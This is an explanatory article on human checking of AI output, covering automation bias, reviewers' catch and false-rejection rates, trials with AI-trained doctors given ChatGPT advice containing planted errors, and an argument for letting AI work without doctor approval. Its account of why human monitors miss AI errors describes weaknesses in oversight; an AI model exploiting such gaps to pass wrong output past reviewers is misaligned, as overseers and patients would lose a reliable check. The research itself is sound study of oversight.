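# Human checking of AI output at work, and whether training in AI's limits is enough

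## What checking AI output involves and how to measure it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks an AI system's output and has the knowledge, time and authority to correct, reject or stop it. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area and a lawyer reviewing a brief that ChatGPT drafted. Many organisations require this check by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. In some fields the law also requires oversight. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

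Employers and regulators who rely on human checks of AI output assume that people will catch the errors and that training will enable them to. The training teaches what is usually called AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use AI output and judge its limits. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving people AI output that contains known errors and counting how many of the errors they correct.

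A diagnostic program may overlook a tumour, or a hiring tool may recommend a weak candidate. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from text and write answers to prompts. They also produce hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist. An invented case can include plausible parties, a court and a date, so the wording alone gives a reader little sign that it is false.

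### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer must notice that something may be wrong, check it against a source independent of the AI, and correct the output if needed. If the AI cites a court case that may be invented, the reviewer can look it up in a legal database. Asking the same chatbot whether the case is real does not count, because the answer comes from the model that made the mistake. The reviewer also needs the authority to remove the error and enough time to do so before the document is sent out.

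Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The reviewer gathers these cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. The cues must be available, and even an expert can fail if the interface hides or delays them. The reviewer must then notice them and read them correctly. To step in, the reviewer needs permission, the skill to make the correction, and a willingness to take responsibility for it. The correction must also take no more effort or money than the organisation will accept. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can undermine all of this by rewarding people for accepting AI output quickly. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

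*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a shorter list from Sterz and colleagues. Effective overseers have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had the knowledge and a sample solution to check against, but only 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many of them tried to check every test anyway, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

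### Automation bias

Much of the vocabulary for failures of oversight comes from the study of aircraft cockpits. As computers took over more of the flying, pilots became supervisors of systems that rarely failed. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the general problem. When designers automate the routine part of a job, the operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and loses practice in the skills needed to handle them.

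Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who named it in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error it causes. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In a 1998 simulator study, they and their colleagues gave professional pilots opportunities to make both. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Later researchers tested whether training could prevent such errors.

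Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. Both terms describe what people do, whatever the reason. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A reviewer who has 15 seconds per answer, or no independent source to consult, will accept wrong answers however sceptical she is, so changing her attitude will not solve either problem.

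### The catch rate and the false rejection rate

Judging a reviewer takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and she reviews 1,000 outputs.

| Of 1,000 outputs | If 50 are wrong | If 10 are wrong |
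|---|---|---|
| Errors she catches | 20 | 4 |
| Errors she lets through | 30 | 6 |
| Correct outputs she rejects | 95 | 99 |
| Share of her rejections that are justified | 17% | 4% |

Whether her checking helps depends on what happens after a false rejection. If a correct document only goes back for a second look, the false rejection just takes extra time. If she replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as always happens when there are only two possible answers, her 95 false rejections become 95 new errors. The total is then 125 wrong outputs, compared with 50 from the AI alone.

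Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to pay reviewers, gives the accuracy of the final output as 1 − *p*(1 − *c*). This formula leaves out false rejections. When there are only two possible answers, including false rejections makes the final error rate *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, so the reviewer improves on the AI only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. For a reviewer who catches 40% of errors, the false rejection rate must stay below about 2.1% when 5% of outputs are wrong, and below about 0.4% when 1% are wrong.

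Neither the catch rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, and one who rejects every tenth output without reading it has a catch rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The gap between the two rates is a rough measure of whether a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that auditors should look at how often reviewers reject and correct outputs, how long they take and whether they are free to decide, but that a high correction rate does not by itself prove that the oversight is good.

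*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates in a realistic rating task. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, first alone and then again with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 errors that a rater could verify from the video. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong and that they should check it, but not that its scores had been altered. An error counted as caught if the rater rated their agreement with the AI's score at 2 or lower out of 5.

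The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, close to the rates for the imaginary reviewer above. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They were also better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). The conditions were favourable in at least two ways. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong, far more than a good system would produce, and the raters had scored every video themselves before they saw the AI's score. They mostly kept their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This protected them from most of the planted errors, but it also meant they made little use of the AI's correct scores.

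### Why better models can make a reviewer less useful

As the table shows, when the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the reviewer's useful corrections fall from 20 to 4, but her false rejections barely change. Fewer errors get through, mainly because the AI makes fewer. The figure of 6 missed errors assumes that she still catches 40% of errors when they are five times rarer, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

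In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, and drivers notice road hazards less when hazards are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the real rate of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks is well below 1%. Wandering attention may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or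 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. Employers also cannot count on extra reviewers to cancel out one another's mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which concerns people who label images of blood cells, explains that reviewers who all see the same low rate of targets can come to miss the same ones.

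These experiments used images, and reading an AI's report for a false sentence is a different task. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) nevertheless applies the finding to AI output in general and argues that highly accurate output can be harder to verify. It also argues that an increase in volume can outweigh a drop in the error rate. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

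People may also try less hard when the AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real score. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Recruiters with the 85% system followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system.

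It is less certain that they also made worse decisions. The difference between the two groups in choosing whom to interview was significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's regressions that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one. He doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, but has more confidence in the findings on time and effort. He also points out that recruiters with the stronger system, which was 85% accurate, would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, so their own interventions lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

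Paying reviewers for accuracy does not easily restore their effort. If the AI errs once in a thousand outputs, a reviewer who checks nothing still delivers 99.9% accuracy, so a careful reviewer earns little more from an accuracy bonus. In the simplest case, the bonus needed to motivate checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI improves.

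### Trusting AI less and judging it better

A reviewer can change how much she rejects without getting better at spotting errors. Suppose she rejects any output that seems suspicious beyond a certain threshold. If a course on hallucinations leads her to lower that threshold, she will catch more errors but also reject more correct output. If her judgment improves, wrong outputs will look more suspicious to her than right ones, so her catch rate can rise while her false rejection rate stays the same or falls.

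*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in an experiment that tested a change to the display rather than a training course. The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had experience buying or assessing used cars, but were not car dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, using photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases by design.

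The advice was multi-modal, meaning it drew on more than one kind of data, in this case photographs and written specifications. Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays. One showed only the AI's overall verdict. Another added separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. A third showed the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the last showed all three verdicts with an explanation for each.

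| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People followed right advice more often with the richest display than with the plainest (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), so the false rejection rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. They also overrode wrong advice less often, so the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, going from 11.6 points to 12.8. People made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more with an AI that was right three times out of four. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same shift would have produced fewer correct decisions. Even with the richest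 display, people were right less often than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

The increase in how often people followed correct advice is statistically solid. The drop in overrides across the four displays could be due to chance (p = 0.218), but the evidence for it is stronger when Mishra and colleagues pool the groups. The override rate was 35.8% among everyone who saw the separate verdicts and 41.9% among everyone who did not (p = 0.040). Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but had no detectable effect on overrides.

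Most of the harm occurred when the photograph verdict and the specification verdict matched. In those cases, showing both cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model. Participants seem to have treated them as independent evidence, although they had learned only more about how the AI reached its answer and nothing new about the car. The participants were lay people who were paid a fixed fee and received no feedback, and professionals with more at stake might have behaved differently.

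### Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

The car buyers, and the recruiters who had the 85% system, did worse than the AI would have done alone, which is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between groups relative to the spread of individual scores; 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

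The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, both of which the AI did with 73% accuracy. People sorting pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

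Most of those experiments predate the wide use of LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a comparison across studies, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

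## Doctors trained in AI literacy who were given wrong advice

Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and at hospitals in Lahore, Pakistan, have run three randomised trials with doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. In the access trial, they compared doctors who could use ChatGPT to diagnose written cases with doctors who could not. In the planted-error trial, they inserted errors into some of ChatGPT's advice. In the traffic-light trial, they tested a display that warned doctors when the advice was doubtful. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at LUMS, led the team.

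### Trained doctors with and without ChatGPT

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier American trial in which access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors who used it. One possible explanation was that the doctors had too little skill and experience in writing prompts.

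*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the access trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty licensed doctors took part, and 58 completed it. According to LUMS, all of them had taken 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the AI's mistakes. They had 75 minutes for up to six cases. One group could use GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, as well as conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, a database of medical research. The other group had only the conventional resources.

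For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Doctors with GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes a case.

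GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas* gives GPT-4o's score as 82.9%. The doctors still outscored it in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. They must have lost more points in the other cases than they gained in these, either because they did not ask GPT-4o the right question or because they did not accept a good answer, but the averages don't show which.

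Both groups in Qazi's trial had taken the training, so the 27.5-point difference measures how much access to GPT-4o helped trained doctors. That comparison does not support the team's conclusion that the trial shows "the critical need for AI education". The contrast with the American trial is some evidence that training helped, but the American doctors also used an older model and worked in a different health system.

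### Errors planted in the advice

The planted-error trial, which ran from June to August 2025, tested whether trained doctors would notice when ChatGPT was wrong. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course. It covered what LLMs can do, prompt engineering (wording a request so that the model gives a useful answer) and critical evaluation of AI output, which was the skill the trial tested.

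Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. Twenty-two doctors were offered GPT-4o's unaltered advice. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. All of them could choose whether to consult the advice, and they could also use conventional resources. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

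Bihorac (2026) retells one of the cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that the doctors had never received. A doctor did not need to know anything about LLMs to catch this error, because the case description included the antibody result but no electromyogram.

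Doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, an adjusted gap of 14.0 points. For the diagnosis doctors chose as most likely, the scores were 76.1% with flawed advice and 90.5% with error-free advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation hurt performance on a case, because they cover all six cases and the advice was wrong in only three. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three, the average loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research. Some doctors therefore never saw the wrong advice, and the loss among those who read it was probably larger still.

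However, the trial does not show how often doctors caught the planted errors, because a doctor who correctly diagnosed myasthenia gravis may have spotted the error or may never have opened the advice.

### The comparisons that the planted-error trial lacked

As Bihorac points out, every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial can't measure how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. But the trial does show that after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating AI output, doctors were still vulnerable to errors that they had the information to catch.

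The study also had no group without AI. The 14-point gap is between doctors given partly wrong advice and doctors given error-free advice, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether its doctors would be better off without ChatGPT. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour did include an unaided baseline, and it showed that wrong advice can be worse than none. According to Bihorac, 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to help.

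Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a doctor would normally see. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong and each caused the same 28-point loss, the average loss would be 1.4 points. But the loss per error might be larger if the prevalence effect extends to reading medical advice, because doctors would then catch a smaller share of errors when most of the advice was right.

The doctors without AI in the access trial cannot stand in for the missing no-AI group, because the two trials' registrations describe different ways of scoring and do not establish that the trials used the same cases. Those doctors averaged 42.6%, while doctors whose advice was wrong in half the cases averaged 73.3%, but this gap does not show that even very unreliable advice is far better than none.

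*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the access trial's registration, gives one or two points for the most likely diagnosis. *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), an early registration of the planted-error trial, uses the same scheme. The MedPath record instead gives nine points for a reasonable diagnosis and 18 for the best one, and fewer points for the findings and next steps. The traffic-light trial's registration matches this later scheme. The table shows the maximum points for a case, assuming one mark for the supporting findings and one for the opposing findings under each diagnosis.

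| Part of the answer | Earlier scheme | Later scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 | 3 |
| Findings for and against each | 12 | 6 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 | 18 |
| Three next steps | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 30 |

A doctor who chose the wrong diagnosis but got everything else right would score 91% under the earlier scheme and 40% under the later one. A planted error that changes the final diagnosis therefore lowers the score far more under the later scheme, so the 14-point gap depends partly on how the researchers weighted the answers. The fall in the score for the most likely diagnosis is easier to interpret.

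### A warning based on three other models

If training does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, a better display might help them see which advice to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in the traffic-light trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 doctors with at least ten hours of AI training. All worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. When doctors in the other group opened the advice, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a rating of the advice on that case, shown as a number and a colour.

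The rating was the mean of ratings from three LLMs of different families. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, gives the rule for the colours. The light was red if the mean fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green only if it was 100%. Suppose that ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets was 80%:

| Ratings from the three models | Mean | Colour |
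|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 40% | 80% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

One model can detect a serious error without turning the light red if the other two miss it, as the middle row shows. If all three share the error, the light is green and the doctor has more reason to accept a wrong diagnosis than she would without the display. The designers kept a general caution on green ratings for this reason, but because it appears every time, it does not help her identify which green light is wrong.

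Doctors who saw the traffic-light display scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. But both groups had been trained and received the same flawed advice, so this is good evidence that changing how advice is displayed can improve the performance of trained doctors. In the used-car experiment, however, showing people separate verdicts from one model made them more likely to accept its errors. The traffic light had the advantage of using models other than the one that gave the advice.

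The trial probably made the display look better than it would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. A fairer test would use errors of that kind and report how often the light was green when the advice was wrong.

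Separate results for correct advice would also help, because an orange or red light on a correct diagnosis could lead a doctor to reject it. An overall score combines any such losses with the errors that the display helped doctors catch. The trial does not show that the display removed about half of the harm from wrong advice, as comparing 7.6 points with 14.0 might suggest. It had no group with error-free advice, and it used a newer model and different doctors.

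### Is wrong advice from AI any worse than wrong advice from a colleague?

In a reply to the planted-error trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. (Rodman was one of the researchers on the American trial that found no significant benefit from GPT-4.) If a respected neurologist had suggested ALS and mentioned an electromyogram, some doctors would have followed her advice too. A fall in accuracy after bad advice therefore doesn't by itself show that people are more easily misled by machines than by colleagues. Doctors can benefit from a second opinion only if they let it influence them, so a wrong one can mislead them.

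None of the Lahore trials compared wrong advice from AI with the same wrong advice from a person, but there is some evidence that doctors treat the two sources alike. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They followed the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or a specialist. This supports the comparison with a colleague, although doctors should be equally willing to follow both sources only if the two are about equally reliable.

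A colleague also differs from an LLM in ways that do not refute the reply but do affect how a hospital should check each source. A specialist who had cited a non-existent electromyogram would have to explain herself when someone asked to see it, and her colleagues would remember. An LLM can give the same wrong answer to doctors in hundreds of hospitals, none of whom knows that the others received it.

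On Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's account, the right response to AI advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor, and on whether the two make the same errors. Together, these conditions give four zones:

| | They mostly err on different cases | They mostly err on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor is more accurate** | The doctor decides, and uses the AI to catch her own mistakes | The AI adds little, and its agreement is weak evidence that she is right |
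| **The AI is more accurate** | The AI's answer is the starting point, and the doctor overrides it when she has specific evidence | The doctor's check adds little, and a useful check has to come from elsewhere |

The overlap limits how many of the AI's errors any reviewer can correct. Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor in 60. With that same accuracy, she could be right in all 20 cases that the AI gets wrong, or in none of them. In the first situation, the two together could in principle get every case right. In the second, she cannot correct any of the AI's errors from her own knowledge, and replacing its answers with hers would either leave the total number of correct answers unchanged or lower it.

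The access trial belongs in the lower left zone. GPT-4o was more accurate than the doctors who used it, but they outscored it in nearly a third of cases, so they and the model did not always make the same errors. On average, the doctors would have done better by following it more often, as long as they still overrode it when they saw a red flag it had missed.

In the planted-error trial, the researchers made the AI much less accurate than it normally was. Suppose that its three unaltered answers named the best diagnosis and the three altered ones named a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who accepted all six would have scored 50% on the most likely diagnosis, or 75% if every wrong answer had earned half marks as a reasonable alternative. The doctors given flawed advice averaged 76.1%, so they did at least as well as they would have by accepting everything, and possibly much better. The trial therefore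 shows automation bias in trained doctors, but it also suggests that their judgment was useful. More scepticism would have helped them here, but it could have lowered doctors' scores in the access trial, where they usually made too little use of an AI that was generally right.

When a doctor and ChatGPT might make the same mistake, other models can provide the missing check only if their mistakes differ from ChatGPT's. In the traffic-light trial, the researchers planted the errors, so they largely assumed this difference.

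Overlap also depends on whether the doctor or the AI answers first. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases and either saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, but the two lists overlapped completely only 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A doctor who tells the AI her diagnosis and is reassured when it agrees may just be getting her own opinion back. For an independent check, she would need to keep her diagnosis to herself until the AI has answered.

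### The case for deferring to the AI

Requiring a doctor's approval can harm patients if the AI is more accurate than she is and she cannot tell when it is wrong. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues that parts of medicine will soon be in this situation. It rejects the physician Robert Wachter's view that doctors with AI will provide the best care and AI alone the "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks, and perhaps many, without a doctor by 2030.

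The argument depends on the harm done when doctors reject correct AI advice. As the AI improves, doctors have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers they could wrongly reject.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the essay's evidence, including 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In these, people with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay suggests two causes. People, especially experts, often distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it.

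Doctors distrust correct output much more often with some AI systems than with others. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent, which works through a case in steps, with a reasoning model that was not an agent. Doctors trusted incorrect output at similar rates, 24% with the agent and 27% with the other model, but their rates of distrusting correct output were 5% with the agent and 53% with the other model. At the higher rate, patients would miss out on many correct diagnoses, and a course that taught only the dangers of trusting AI could make this distrust worse.

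Some of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In one comparison, Microsoft's diagnostic system found the right answer about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the studies used simulated cases. According to Medical Economics, Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a company that Neal Khosla runs. Both men stand to gain if hospitals accept the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

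Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, responds that medicine's decades of experience in improving care are a reason for caution. Researchers in that field traditionally distinguish the structure of care, the process and the outcome for the patient, and scores on written cases measure the process at best. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Patients may prefer a doctor, but that does not answer the claim that a doctor's review can make a diagnosis less accurate.

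Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the doctor and the AI with. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, which summarises another paper by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends asking whether a person and an AI together do better than human reasoning alone. Emanuel and his co-authors ask whether the pair does better than the AI alone. In the access trial, doctors using GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher than doctors without it, but 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone. A hospital that must have a doctor on every case can reasonably use the first comparison, but one deciding whether to require a doctor's approval needs the second.

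Whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate can also change within a single case. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which LLMs were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (differential diagnosis). A rule of deferring to the more accurate party could therefore favour the AI at one step and the doctor at another, and an average score would not show this difference.

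A doctor can often find out more from the patient's record. When doctors outscored GPT-4o, Qazi's explanation was that they had noticed something the AI missed. The woman with myasthenia gravis had an antibody result that pointed away from ALS. A doctor who checked the AI's diagnosis against each finding in the notes could have caught that error while still accepting most of what the AI got right. Checking in this way is a narrower skill than general scepticism about AI, and it depends on medical knowledge and time as well as AI literacy.

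## Consultants given training, and consultants who challenged the model

Every doctor in the Lahore trials had taken a course in AI literacy, so those trials could not show what the course changed. An earlier experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, compared trained people with untrained ones. Dell'Acqua, who had run the study of recruiters, helped design it. In May and June 2023, 758 of the firm's consultants worked on realistic business tasks, and some of the consultants used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reported the results, first as a working paper that September and later in the journal *Organization Science*.

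The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what a model can and cannot do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it, so she cannot easily tell in advance which to give to the model.

### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers gave 385 consultants tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch. The other 373 worked on a business case that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session. The work counted towards annual bonuses, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

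In the business case, the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company called Kleding wanted to know which of its three brands (men, women or kids) to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial results and notes of interviews with people inside the company. The researchers made the spreadsheet look complete by itself, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. A consultant could find the right brand by reading the interviews carefully and then rechecking the figures, or by guiding GPT-4 through the reasoning. Someone who pasted all the material into GPT-4 and just asked the question would get a wrong recommendation.

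| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the note, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points lower than the group without it. BCG's own publications describe the gap as 23%, because 19 points is 23% of the 84.5% that the group without GPT-4 got right.

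Graders who did not know the right answer scored the notes for coherence, and using GPT-4 raised the scores even when the recommendation was wrong. Wrong notes written without GPT-4 averaged 5.3, and those written with it scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after statistical adjustment. That would put them at around 7, above the 6.0 for correct notes written without AI. The estimate is rough because only 20 consultants in the group without AI chose the wrong brand, but it suggests that a manager reviewing these notes could not have identified the bad advice by how well it was argued.

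Both groups with GPT-4 did reliably worse than the group without it. The evidence that training further reduced performance is weaker. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a difference between trained and untrained users that misses the usual 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.082 to 0.095 depending on the adjustments. The percentages imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of training that runs from a loss of about 22 percentage points to a gain of about 1. So the training may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much on this case.

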